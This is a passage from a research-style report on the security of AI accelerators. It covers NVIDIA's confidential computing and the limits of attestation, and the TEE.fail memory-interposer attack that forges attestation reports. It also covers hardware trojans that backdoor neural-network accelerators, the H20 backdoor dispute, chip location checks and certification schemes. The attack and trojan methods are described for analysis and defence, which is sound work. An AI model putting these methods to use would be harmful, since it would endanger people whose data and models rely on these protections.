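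Full confidential mode restricts several side channels on the GPU. It disables the performance counters and debugging port, and lets a server's remote-management controller learn only the card's general health. It also gives each GPU to one virtual machine at a time, which prevents other customers from timing its caches. This protection is effective, but it means nobody can share the card. Nertney and Mandakolathur list the attacks that the design covers and those it excludes, and neither list includes power or electromagnetic measurements.

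### What attestation does and does not establish

A successful attestation gives the customer good evidence that a genuine NVIDIA GPU started with approved firmware and settings. Without it, the host's operator could install old firmware or turn protections off unnoticed. However, attestation does not show that the approved firmware is free of flaws.

Attestation can't detect a mistake in firmware that NVIDIA has approved. If NVIDIA unknowingly signs flawed firmware and adds its hash to the approved list, every GPU running that firmware reports the correct hash, and every verifier accepts it. Once someone finds the mistake, NVIDIA can publish a corrected version and withdraw approval from the old one, and attestation then helps customers avoid the flawed one. Secure boot has the same limitation. It confirms that firmware is authentic but, as Gu and colleagues write, "cannot guarantee that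 the firmware is free of vulnerabilities".

A GPU can fail attestation without having been attacked. On Hopper, NVIDIA can repair a GPU by permanently switching off a faulty memory channel, which changes the attestation measurements. Drivers before version r550.127.05 don't recognise the change, so a genuine, repaired GPU can fail. Operators who see these harmless failures may learn to ignore the check.

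Attestation also protects only customers who carry it out. According to the white paper, CUDA programs can run only after attestation succeeds. According to the release notes, however, the driver waits only for a "ready" flag, which either the attestation software or the user can set. A user who sets the flag by hand can use the GPU without attestation. In NVIDIA's developer mode, which turns the performance counters back on, the flag is set from the start. Attestation would fail in that mode, but a customer who skipped it might not notice that the mode was on.

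### What outside researchers found on the H100

Gu and colleagues studied one H100 connected to a confidential virtual machine on a server with AMD processors. They modified NVIDIA's open kernel drivers to record each step, put their own version of an encryption library under the closed CUDA software, and read the shared memory from the host, as an attacker would. They mainly asked whether data stayed secret and unaltered as it crossed PCIe.

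Researchers first tested the firewall by reading all 16 megabytes of the GPU's control-register space four bytes at a time. Of about 4.2 million reads, 7.94% returned a non-zero value in normal mode, compared with 0.02% (1,042 reads) in confidential mode. This is strong evidence that the firewall hides most of the registers. It is unknown whether the remaining ones are safe to expose, because NVIDIA doesn't document what they do.

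The researchers then identified six paths that data takes between the virtual machine and the GPU:

| Path | What they found |
|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU System Processor | Contents encrypted, but queue information readable and open to change |
| Memory transfers through that processor | Large transfers take longer, which may reveal their size |
| Reports of memory faults | A visible pointer shows when a fault occurs; low risk |
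| Memory shared between CPU and GPU | Queue information for the Secure Processor unprotected, but its commands are signed |
| Memory wiping | Commands signed but readable; completion signals unprotected |
| CUDA programs and their data | Not established, because the software is closed |

The first path has the clearest weakness. The driver encrypts each command but leaves some metadata unencrypted, such as the command's sequence number and number of parts. A host that reads this metadata can follow the GPU's activity and often infer the type of command. The host can also change the pointers to the next command, which Gu and colleagues say could make the GPU reorder, repeat or skip commands.

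The weakness in memory wiping matters because wiping removes the previous customer's data. The Secure Processor verifies each wiping command, so a host can't alter one undetected. But the processor can decrypt messages and not encrypt them, so it reports that it has finished through an unprotected signal, which a host could tamper with. The researchers did not show that anyone could recover a previous customer's data this way.

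None of the experiments extracted a prompt or a model's weights. In the 4,394 transfers that revealed the timing leak, for example, those of 4,096 bytes took clearly longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes. An observer could learn something about activity from this difference, but very little about content. The team recommends encrypting the labels as well as the commands, and either making transfers take a constant time or adding random delays. It reported its findings to NVIDIA, but the paper does not record a reply.

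The study's most important limit is the gap in the table's last row. CUDA's path carries user data and model weights, but the researchers could observe it less than any other path. They saw the CUDA software obtain the right kinds of key, but they label their explanation of how it should use them as speculation. In their conference slides, Gu and colleagues conclude that the system "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it", though the evidence that the context is not always secured is stronger than the evidence that the bulk data is.

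Closed documentation makes NVIDIA's accelerators hard to assess. The company's public overviews show the security processors in diagrams but don't explain how they interact, and its patents are worded so broadly that they could fit many designs. Outsiders can still find flaws, but they can't confirm that paths they can't examine are safe.

### TEE.fail and the borrowed GPU report

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, attacked the CPU half of confidential computing, which NVIDIA's half depends on. They first published the attack in October 2025. They placed a small device called an interposer between a server's DDR5 memory and its motherboard, and recorded the encrypted data passing between them. Their equipment, built from second-hand parts with simple soldering tools, cost less than $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000. The attacker also needs control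 of the host's operating system, but confidential computing is supposed to protect data even then.

The attack works because server CPUs, unlike NVIDIA's GPUs when they encrypt PCIe traffic, encrypt memory without an increasing counter. The same data at the same address therefore always produces the same ciphertext, and an observer who sees a ciphertext repeat knows that the data was the same. The researchers used these repetitions to work out which values an Intel processor was looking up while it signed a message, and recovered the secret key from those values.

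The researchers took the key from a machine that Intel rated as fully up to date. Intel uses this key to certify a processor's attestations, so the researchers could use it to sign a report that any computer was running a protected virtual machine.

This affected GPUs because a customer needs to know that the virtual machine is protected, that the GPU is genuine, and that the GPU belongs to that virtual machine. The CPU's report covers the virtual machine and NVIDIA's report covers the GPU, but *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (Goodin, 2025) explains that NVIDIA's report isn't tied to a particular virtual machine. Normally, trusted software in the protected virtual machine establishes that connection by asking its own GPU for a report. Once an attacker can forge the CPU's report, that trusted software may not be there.

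The researchers used this gap to present a GPU report from a different computer as their own. They tested the attack on two applications built with dstack, a toolkit for confidential services. One hosted programming notebooks and the other was an interface to a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no hardware protection, and the researchers wrote on their website that they did not own a GPU.

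TEE.fail took away the customer's reason for believing that an NVIDIA GPU's report described the machine holding their data. The report itself was genuine, and the attack did not extract a key from the GPU, decrypt its traffic or read its memory. Goodin's claim that TEE.fail defeats the protections of NVIDIA, AMD and Intel therefore needs qualifying for NVIDIA. For someone sending private messages to a chatbot, though, the result could be as bad as if the GPU itself had been compromised.

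An attacker who owns a suitable server can extract its key at leisure and use it to impersonate a protected machine elsewhere, without breaking into a well-guarded data centre. The risk is therefore greatest for services that accept any computer with a valid attestation. Customers are much safer if they know that the machine is in a major cloud provider's building, but attestation alone doesn't prove where the machine is. Daniel Genkin, one of the researchers, told Goodin that users have no way to tell whether a server is "in a reputable facility or an attacker's basement".

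### How the vendors replied

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the research applies to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and its Xeon 6 processors, and repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. An Intel spokesman told Goodin that fuller protection for memory would bring significant costs. The researchers had also recovered signing keys from software inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's newest processors. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no fix because AMD, too, considers such attacks out of scope.

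NVIDIA's position is less clear. It told Goodin that physical controls, together with controls such as those in Intel TDX, reduce the risk to GPUs. Two months before the attack became public, its white paper had excluded only "sophisticated" physical attacks. Nertney and Mandakolathur listed protection against "basic" ones, including interposers on PCIe and DDR memory, among the design's goals. NVIDIA encrypts PCIe traffic itself, but it leaves protection of the host's DDR memory to Intel and AMD, which exclude this kind of attack. A customer who read only NVIDIA's paper would reasonably expect protection against DDR interposers, which neither CPU maker offers.

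Customers have made similar mistakes. Goodin found more than a dozen organisations whose public descriptions of these protections were confusing, misleading or false, though some described them accurately elsewhere. In a post about securing chat sessions, for example, Anthropic wrote that the technology "includes protections against physical attacks".

The exclusions are understandable. Intel's older design encrypted memory more strongly but covered at most 512 megabytes. A server may need a terabyte, and nobody has yet found an efficient way to protect that much memory as strongly. But existing processors will keep the weakness, since Intel has told the researchers that updating a chip's internal code can't change how the chip encrypts memory.

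Intel (2026) offers a service that attests a confidential virtual machine and its NVIDIA GPUs in one procedure, but a forged CPU report could still undermine the combined result. Chuang and colleagues recommend that services also verify a machine's location, or accept only specific processors they know are in secure buildings, and some services have begun to do so. These checks would exclude a server in an attacker's basement, but the customer would still have to trust the people who run the approved building.

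## Hidden circuits and remote controls that testing can miss

Attestation can't show that a GPU's circuits match their design, so it can't rule out a hardware trojan, which is a malicious change to the circuits. The trojan has a trigger that responds to a rare condition, such as a particular value on a set of wires. The trigger then activates a payload, which might change an answer, leak a key or switch the chip off.

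*FINN-Tro* (2026) describes a simple trojan in an accelerator generated by an automated design tool. The trigger is a counter, and the payload adds to the network's final scores, subtracts from them or swaps them. The trojan went undetected through the whole design process. On a small reprogrammable board, it lowered the network's accuracy while barely affecting its speed, and it left the original model and weights intact.

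### Where someone could add a trojan

Few companies make a chip alone. A designer typically licenses some circuit blocks from other suppliers, uses software to turn the design into a layout, and sends the layout to an outside factory, or foundry. A supplier could deliver a block that already contains a trojan, someone could alter the files on their way to the foundry, or the foundry could change the layout before production.

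Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, consider an attacker who only swaps one standard cell (a small ready-made circuit such as a logic gate) for another from the same library. A single foundry employee with access to the files could do this, as could an outsider who broke into the foundry's file storage. Attackers at different stages of the supply chain could also cooperate, and NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) proposes a way to score how serious such combinations are.

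A malicious supplier might not need a trigger. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026) considers a supplier who alters the multiply-and-add circuits so that they wear out early. The supplier wants the chip to pass the designer's tests and then start making errors in service.

### A trojan in a commercial accelerator design

In the most complete demonstration, *Evil from Within* (2023), Warnecke, Speith and colleagues put a trojan into the Xilinx DPU, a commercial accelerator design. They ran the modified design on the FPGA, a reprogrammable chip, of a ZCU104 board. The accelerator ran VGG-16, an image classifier trained on German traffic signs. The trojan was designed to make the classifier read a stop sign as "right of way" whenever the image contained a chosen pattern.

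A foundry usually makes an accelerator before anyone has trained the model it will run, so the attacker can't build the harmful weights into the chip. The researchers' trojan therefore stays empty until someone programs it in the field. The attacker first needs access to the design or the factory, and must later get a device containing the chip and extract the model from it.

Space on the chip is also limited, so the attacker wants to replace as few weights as possible. If x is a picture of a stop sign and T is the pattern, the problem is:

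*Find the change δ to the weights θ with the fewest non-zero entries for which f_(θ+δ)(x) is still "stop" and f_(θ+δ)(x + T) is "right of way".*

The sparsest solution changed only two weights, but by so much that converting the model to 8-bit numbers altered almost every other weight in the final layer. Warnecke and colleagues instead used a method that changed more weights by smaller amounts.

The accelerator can't hold the whole model at once, so it loads weights in portions. The trojan detects the memory addresses of the targeted portions and replaces a few of the incoming weights. The copy in the host's memory never changes, so checksums on that copy, like those described earlier for bit flips, would pass.

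With 30 weights replaced, the pattern worked 78.15% of the time, and replacing more raised this to about 83%. Accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed at about 94%, the same as for the clean 8-bit model. The trojan enlarged the circuit by 0.24% and added no delay. The paper gives the 30 weights as 0.069% of the model's parameters, but that percentage fits the final layer, which has about 44,000 weights, rather than the whole network, which has many millions.

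The researchers planted the trojan themselves in a laboratory, and they programmed it by reloading the FPGA, which nobody can do to an ordinary finished chip. They argue that the attack would also work on fixed chips such as Google's TPU, which has a similar architecture, but they did not build such a chip. Neither their paper nor *FINN-Tro* reports a confirmed trojan in an AI accelerator that a customer had bought. This is only weak evidence that there are none, because a well-designed trojan is hard to find.

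### Why passing every test leaves the question open

Suppose a trojan waits for one particular 64-bit value. There are 2^64 possible values, or about 18 billion billion. Testing a billion of them every second would take

*2^64 / 10^9 ≈ 1.8 × 10^10 seconds, or about 585 years.*

A tester with a million identical chips could divide the work and finish in about five hours. But each extra bit in the trigger doubles the work, and the attacker can lengthen the trigger to 128 bits with a little more circuitry. The same million chips would then need about 10^16 years.

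In practice, testers try only a small sample of values. A trillion random values would have about a 1 in 18 million chance of including the 64-bit trigger. Even trying every value individually would miss a trojan that waits for two values in sequence, or for a counter to reach a higher number than it can during the test. Factory tests would not reveal the trojan that Warnecke and colleagues built, because it does no harm until somebody programs it.

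Factory tests can also miss trojans because, as *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) explains, engineers choose test inputs for the original design, to catch typical manufacturing defects. In a built-in self-test, the chip condenses its responses into a short signature and compares it with the expected one. Many different responses share the same signature, so an attacker can design a trojan that still produces the expected signature.

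Functional tests can catch a trojan that is always active or has a common trigger, but they cannot rule out one with a rare trigger.

### What imaging, comparison and monitoring can add

A laboratory can look for the trojan without triggering it by imaging the chip. It grinds or etches the chip away, photographs the exposed structures with an electron microscope and compares the pictures with the intended layout. This destroys the chip, so the laboratory can examine only a sample of the chips. If a supplier had altered one chip in a hundred, a laboratory that picked ten at random would get no altered ones about 90% of the time. X-ray methods can leave the chip intact, but they either need a particle accelerator or show less detail.

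Some trojans may not show up in images of a chip. Dorschel and colleagues studied public images of four chips, with features from 90 down to 28 nanometres. An earlier team had deliberately swapped cells in these chips, and its detection method missed swaps only in the 28-nanometre chip. Dorschel and colleagues' method found every swap. However, the cell libraries for all four chips also contained pairs of cells that do opposite things but look the same, or nearly the same, in the images. The researchers used such pairs to design a backdoor in a small processor. The backdoor would give an attacker extra privileges, and this kind of inspection would not reveal it.

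The problem was worst at 28 nanometres. Current AI accelerators have much smaller features, which is a reason to expect more difficulty with them, though the study included none. More expensive microscopy might distinguish some of the lookalike cells. Designers can also avoid these cells with little increase in chip area or loss of speed.

Comparing a chip with its design can expose a trojan only if the design doesn't contain it. If the designer or a block supplier adds the trojan, the chip matches its layout. Formal verification, a mathematical check of the circuit, doesn't help much if the malicious company does it. An investigator then has to reconstruct the circuit from images and identify which functions don't belong, which Warnecke and colleagues consider infeasible in practice.

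Comparing a chip's power use or other signals with those of a trusted chip can reveal a trojan without damaging either chip. According to the 2015 paper, this method typically detects trojans as small as a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the size of the design. The traffic-sign trojan, at 0.24%, is larger and might be detectable if a trusted chip existed. But even with a detection limit of a ten-thousandth, a trojan on a chip with 80 billion transistors could use up to 8 million of them and go undetected.

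Operators can also monitor a chip in use by running some requests again in software and comparing the answers. Unlike in factory testing, the attacker's real trigger passes through the system, but repeating every request would defeat the purpose of having an accelerator. An operator who rechecks 1% of requests has about a 3% chance of rechecking at least one of three triggered ones. The comparison must also tolerate the small rounding differences that Möller and colleagues found between honest GPUs. Dedicated monitoring circuits on the chip avoid some of this work, but a malicious foundry could alter them too.

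### The dispute over NVIDIA's H20

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a Hopper-generation GPU for the Chinese market. The US government had allowed sales to resume about two weeks earlier, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. The regulator asked NVIDIA to explain the chip's "backdoor" risks and hand over supporting documents.

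Its statement, which TRT World quotes, gave two grounds: US lawmakers had called for tracking in exported chips, and American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's technologies for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely were "mature". The lawmakers' proposal concerned future chips, so it is not evidence about the H20. The statement did not name the experts, identify a suspicious circuit or describe a test. The summons is not a finding, and Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* adds that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law.

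NVIDIA denied the same day that its chips had backdoors giving anyone remote access or control. Five days later, on 5 August, it published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a post that also opposed American proposals for remote shutdown. The post points to the Clipper chip, a US encryption chip of 1993 with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws. NVIDIA argues that a kill switch would help hackers and damage trust in American technology, which gives it a believable motive for leaving one out. But the post mentions "independent validation" only as a general principle and cites no report on the H20, so buyers have to rely on the company's own assurance.

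### How location verification works, and what Congress proposes

The claim about tracking had some basis, though not as a hidden feature. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method that uses a GPU's existing ability to prove its identity. A server at a known location sends the GPU a message, and the GPU signs a reply. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so the round-trip time t sets a limit on the distance d:

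*d ≤ 200,000 km/s × t / 2.*

A reply within 10 milliseconds means the GPU is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. A chip in Shenzhen, some 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, would take at least 25 milliseconds to reply over fibre to a server there. A slow reply proves little, because network congestion also causes delay. The method also depends on the signing key staying inside the chip.

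Engineers had already demonstrated location checks on NVIDIA's H100, which belongs to the same Hopper generation as the H20. This shows that Hopper hardware could support such checks with suitable software, but not that the H20 was secretly reporting its location, let alone that anyone could switch it off.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, aims to stop smugglers from moving exported chips to countries such as China. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism", which could be hardware, firmware, software or periodic inspections of the buyer's site. The bill therefore doesn't require a hidden circuit. It also wouldn't let anyone disable a diverted chip (Infobae, *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista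 que sí puede rastrear sus*, 2026). Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, plans a stricter proposal next year that would make advanced chips verify a licence before going online, which would be much closer to the remote control that NVIDIA opposes.

The industry's position has shifted. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports Foster's claim that NVIDIA representatives told him they could do it. He said they put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not confirm his account.

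NVIDIA's own products are better evidence. In December 2025, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described optional software that estimates a GPU's location from communication delays. The software was due first on Blackwell chips, and NVIDIA was still exploring support for Hopper. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said that some cloud providers outside the US would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool to verify their chips' identity and location. The tool already covered more than 100,000 GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

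This doesn't contradict the 2025 denial, since NVIDIA has announced the tool openly and it is software. But it weakens one of the post's arguments, which contrasted hardware controls with "optional software features, controlled by the user", because the software is no longer optional for the affected providers.

Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed by 4 December 2026 to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass the bill, so the tracking requirement was not yet law.

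### What an H20 buyer could check

A single documented backdoor would settle the dispute in the regulator's favour. NVIDIA has no equally simple way to prove its denial, and a buyer's own checks reach only so far:

| Possible feature | What a buyer can do | What the check could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Software that reports the chip's location | Inspect the host's software and log its network traffic | Reports hidden inside traffic that the buyer has to allow |
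| Firmware that accepts a remote shutdown command | Use attestation to confirm the firmware version | A function that NVIDIA itself approved |
| A circuit that disables the chip | Destroy and image some chips | Lookalike cells, altered chips outside the sample, or a function in the original design |

Attestation is least useful here because it relies on the approval of NVIDIA, the company under suspicion. Imaging has a similar problem, because a buyer without the confidential layout has nothing to compare the images with.

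Keeping the machines off outside networks is probably the most practical precaution. It blocks location reports and shutdown commands sent over the internet, whether they depend on software, firmware or a circuit. It would not stop a trojan triggered by a count of operations or a pattern in the data. A cloud company that serves customers over the internet also can't isolate its machines this way.

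## Which standards and reviews apply to accelerators

A buyer who can't inspect an accelerator can look for an independent review, and some chips have had one. NVIDIA's H100 has a certificate from a US government programme, and several industry schemes and laws partly cover accelerators. Accelerators therefore have some standard assurance, but each scheme checks either one part of the accelerator, such as its encryption or firmware, or the larger product that contains it, such as a server or a car.

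### FIPS 140-3 and the H100

FIPS 140-3 is a US government standard for cryptographic modules. A module is the hardware, software and firmware that encrypts data, checks signatures and handles keys within a stated boundary. That boundary may contain much less than the whole product a customer buys. Thales TCT's *fips 140 certifications* describes a server whose validated module is a card inside it.

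NIST heads the validation programme, which it runs with the Canadian government. An accredited laboratory tests the module and sends a report to the programme's reviewers, who can question the report before issuing a certificate. The laboratory gives the module inputs whose correct encrypted outputs are already known and checks that the results match exactly. It also checks how the module creates and erases keys, and whether it tests itself.

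The standard has four levels. Level 2 adds two main requirements to Level 1: the module must show visible signs of tampering, and it must distinguish between roles, such as operator and administrator. Levels 3 and 4 require stronger physical barriers and can require the module to erase its secrets during a break-in.

The H100 completed FIPS validation at Level 2 under certificate #5446, according to Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*. Corsec is the consultancy that worked with NVIDIA on the validation, so its statement that FIPS validation gives users "a high degree of product security" is partly an advertisement for its own service.

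The process took about 29 months:

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| 22 February 2024 | The H100 joins NIST's list of modules at a laboratory |
| 17 August 2025 | It is still on that list |
| 25 July 2026 | It is in the programme's review, at the stage for resolving comments |
| 28 July to 5 August 2026 | NIST probably issues the certificate |

The first two dates come from sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* (2025) and the third from its *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026), both archived copies of NIST's lists. The last row is an inference from atsec's *Cryptographic Testing*, which dates certificate #5445 to 28 July and #5461 to 5 August. The certificate numbers on that list rise with the dates.

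At least 18 of the 29 months passed before the laboratory's report reached NIST's reviewers. The laboratory may not have been testing the chip for all of that time, because a module can join the list once the vendor has a contract and the laboratory has the module and its documents (NIST, 2026). NIST calls the list "a marketing service for vendors" and has no detailed information about the modules on it.

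The delay is also poor evidence of problems with the H100. Two security modules from Marvell joined the same list in March 2024 and were still there in November 2026, though some old entries may belong to stalled projects. The main drawback for buyers is that the evidence arrives late. The H100 went on sale in 2022, so customers used it for years before the certificate existed.

### What certificate #5446 covers

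The certificate's usefulness depends on what the boundary encloses. Corsec's announcement names the whole GPU but doesn't describe the boundary. It refers readers to the module's security policy, the public document in which a vendor defines the boundary and lists the approved algorithms. A buyer should check the policy to see whether the boundary encloses the whole card or only a security processor, which firmware versions the laboratory tested, and which settings the GPU needs to run in its approved mode.

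Even if the boundary enclosed the whole card, the certificate wouldn't be a general review of the GPU. The laboratory might confirm that the encryption circuit transforms every test message correctly, but the driver can still leave data unencrypted that it should have protected, as it does with the H100's queue information.

Cryptographic tests don't disturb the memory that holds their keys and data, so they can't show whether the GPU would resist Rowhammer. Level 2 also sets no minimum resistance to attacks that measure power use or electromagnetic emissions.

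Certificate #5446 moves one property of the H100, that the module inside the boundary meets the standard's rules for cryptography, from "claimed by the vendor" to "certified against a stated requirement", two of the five conditions in the opening section. This is useful because confidential computing depends on sound encryption and keys, and a customer can't easily test either. The certificate doesn't change the status of the separation of customers, the correctness of the arithmetic or the absence of hidden functions in the circuits.

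### AMD, Amazon, Google and NVIDIA's newer chips

Other accelerator makers also submit modules to NIST, but mostly for different chips. On 28 November 2026, the laboratory list had 226 entries, one of which NIST did not display. No TPU, Amazon Trainium, AMD Instinct GPU or NVIDIA GPU appeared by name in the other 225.

AMD's entry is the Versal ACAP, which combines processor cores with reprogrammable logic. It is the closest entry to an accelerator, since customers can use some Versal chips to run neural networks. Amazon's entries include two for Nitro, the hardware that handles networking and storage in its cloud. Nitro could help protect data on its way to a Trainium chip, but these entries don't cover the chip itself.

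Google has five entries, for random numbers, storage encryption and similar functions. Intel has submitted modules with several of the same names. The matching names suggest, but don't prove, that the modules belong to hardware the two companies share and not to a TPU.

A module leaves the laboratory list when its report reaches NIST and leaves the review queue when it receives a certificate, so the absence of a TPU from the list in November doesn't prove that Google has never certified one. A small module inside an accelerator could also be listed under a name that doesn't mention the accelerator.

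sec-certs' *NVIDIA Vera PSC Cryptographic Module* (2026) records that the module entered NIST's queue on 21 August 2026 and was still under review on 6 November. Vera is a data-centre CPU that NVIDIA pairs with its GPUs. PSC stands for Platform Security Controller, which NVIDIA describes as a security engine embedded in some of its devices. Although the module's name includes Vera, a certificate would cover only the security engine, not the rest of the CPU or the GPU beside it.

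Vendors' headlines can blur the distinction further. One from wolfSSL, which makes encryption software, reads *NVIDIA Jetson GPU boards getting FIPS 140-3 OE certification*. Jetson boards are small NVIDIA boards for robots and other devices. OE stands for "operational environment", a combination of hardware and operating system on which a laboratory tests the encryption software. The validation in progress is for wolfSSL's software running on the board and would not certify the board's GPU.

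### Common Criteria and the platform profile

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of computing products. Each of its protection profiles lists the requirements for one type of product. The vendor writes a document called a security target to explain how its product meets the profile. A laboratory then checks the product, and a national body (NIAP in the United States) issues the certificate.

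The profile most relevant to accelerators is the one for general-purpose computing platforms, whose second version appeared in April 2026. It covers accelerators only as parts of a larger machine. NIAP defines a platform as hardware that can host an operating system, a virtualization system or more than one application. A GPU and its firmware can be part of such a platform, but a GPU card can't host an operating system, so NVIDIA or AMD probably couldn't certify a card by itself under this profile. The certificate would carry the server's name, so finding certified products that include accelerators means searching the lists for servers too, and then checking which GPU was in the server the laboratory tested.

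The central requirement is that a platform must refuse to run firmware changed outside the authorized update process. Without that protection, one customer renting an accelerator might leave malicious firmware on the machine to attack the next customer. NIAP lists an attacker's permanent presence in firmware among the threats a platform must address.

The evaluation is shallow, however. sec-certs' *Protection Profile for General Purpose Computing Platform, Version 2.0* (2026) lists the kinds of evidence the profile demands, using Common Criteria's codes. Two of them show how far an evaluator goes:

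- **ADV_FSP.1** asks for a basic description of the product's interfaces. Common Criteria has separate codes for examining the internal design and the source code, and neither is on the profile's list.
- **AVA_VAN.1** is the lowest of five grades of vulnerability analysis. The evaluator searches public sources for known weaknesses, then tries attacks that a person with little skill or equipment could carry out.

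A search of public sources can find only published work. A competent evaluator of a server with an RTX A6000 should now find the Rowhammer papers and ask how the maker deals with the attacks. If no outside researcher has tested a server's GPU for Rowhammer, the same search would find nothing. The evaluator could then complete the analysis properly without learning whether the memory is safe, and the certificate would not establish that it is.

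The profile's assumptions also suit an office server better than a shared accelerator. NIAP assumes that administrators act in the organisation's interest, whereas confidential computing is designed for cases where they may not. A certificate under the profile is therefore weak evidence that NVIDIA's confidential computing is secure. NIAP also assumes that the platform's developers and builders are not hostile, and that nobody has stolen the manufacturer's firmware signing key.

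The physical protection required depends on the use case the vendor chooses. One use case covers servers in a secure data centre and adds no physical safeguards, because the building is supposed to provide them. Another adds such safeguards for servers that may lack a protected building or that face stricter rules. Two servers could therefore both be certified under the same profile even though only one had to resist physical tampering.

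A vendor might be able to get a certificate for part of an accelerator. NIAP lets a vendor leave a dedicated security component out of a platform's evaluation if the component passes an evaluation under its own profile. The security processor in a GPU might qualify as such a component. As with the Vera module, the certificate would cover only that component, not the arithmetic units, the memory or the separation of customers.

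### Firmware reviews through the Open Compute Project

The Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware, launched its Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.) scheme in 2023. Large cloud companies had been commissioning separate audits of the same devices, and OCP wanted one review that many buyers could use. S.A.F.E. comes closer to having an outsider read all of an accelerator's firmware than FIPS 140-3 or NIAP's profile, neither of which requires it.

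The device's vendor chooses a reviewer from OCP's list of approved companies and gives the reviewer access to the source code. The reviewer reports any weaknesses to the vendor, who can fix them before the review ends. The reviewer then issues a short public report that identifies the exact firmware by its hash and lists the remaining problems with a severity score for each. The full report stays with the vendor.

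A review doesn't end in a pass or fail. OCP leaves the buyer to judge how much a flaw matters, since the same flaw can be serious for one buyer and hardly matter to another. A weakness that requires physical access, for instance, is a bigger problem for a camera on a street than for a server in a guarded hall. This approach is sensible, but it assumes that the buyer has someone who can understand the report. OCP also defines three review scopes, so the existence of a report doesn't by itself show how much the reviewer examined. Each report records which scope the reviewer used.

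These reviews provide some evidence that firmware is sound, which attestation doesn't, but they don't show which machines run it. A customer can check whether a GPU runs the reviewed firmware by comparing the hash in the GPU's signed report with the hash in the review, provided both measure the same code in the same way. If the hashes match, someone outside the chipmaker has looked for flaws in the firmware that is handling the customer's data.

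Evidence from a firmware review goes out of date quickly, because it applies to one hash and the next update has a new one. The vendor also pays the reviewer, just as it pays the laboratory under FIPS and Common Criteria. A firmware review can't detect a malicious circuit or determine how many activations a memory row can withstand.

### Cars and medical devices

Car makers have used safety standards for computer chips for longer than cloud companies have. ISO 26262 covers harm caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems in vehicles, and one part of it is devoted to semiconductors. A chipmaker can develop a chip for an assumed use before it knows which car will contain it, but the car maker must later check that the assumptions fit the car.

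The standard grades hazards from A to D. For D, the strictest, it recommends a rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one in 100 million hours, for random hardware failures that would defeat the safety goal. Designers can work towards that rate with duplicated circuits, self-tests and ECC.

The ISO 26262 target covers only random failures, so compliance is good evidence about reliability but only indirect evidence about security. Some of the circuits that detect random failures may also detect faults caused by an attacker.

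ISO/SAE 21434 covers deliberate attacks on vehicles. It requires companies to identify threats, estimate their risk and manage them from design until the end of support. Car makers and suppliers must also agree on who does what, which is how the standard comes to apply to chip suppliers. NVIDIA announced in January 2025 that TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, had certified its automotive engineering processes under the standard. Such a certificate shows that a company has an organised way of finding and handling threats, but not that any particular chip withstood an attack.

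In the United States, the rules for medical devices apply to the finished device. The law requires the maker of a connected device to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for dealing with vulnerabilities and a list of the device's software components. In its guidance, the FDA also asks for a threat model and security testing, including penetration tests.

The maker of a medical scanner that uses a GPU to analyse images would have to account for the GPU's driver and libraries as software it did not write, and follow the chipmaker's security notices. If a notice recommended switching on ECC, the scanner's maker would need to decide whether the scanner was affected and what to do. The chipmaker submits nothing to the FDA unless it makes a medical device itself. The GPU's circuits do not belong on a list of software, so the FDA's reviewers would probably see them only if the scanner's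 maker included them in the threat model.

### What EU law requires

The Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 is the EU rule that applies most directly to chips. It covers products with digital elements that can connect to a device or a network, including hardware components sold separately. A company that sells an accelerator card in the EU therefore has its own duties under the Act, even if the buyer puts the card in a larger machine. Under the Act as adopted, most of these duties apply from December 2027.

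A manufacturer will have to assess a product's security risks, sell it without known exploitable vulnerabilities and provide security updates during a support period. Rowhammer will be a difficult case because the maker of a vulnerable card would have to show that measures such as ECC and an IOMMU reduce the risk enough.

Under the Act, manufacturers of most products can assess their own compliance. But makers of "important" products, which include microprocessors and custom chips with security-related functions, must either follow recognised standards in full or bring in an outside assessor. An accelerator with secure boot and attestation might belong to this group, depending on how regulators interpret the categories. Their interpretation will largely determine whether the Act produces independent evidence about accelerators or mainly declarations by their makers.

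The Act also applies only when a company puts a product on the market, so it may not cover chips that their maker never sells. These include some of the most widely used accelerators. Google, for example, keeps many of its TPUs in its own data centres and rents out access to them. Other EU rules on network security cover large cloud services, though.

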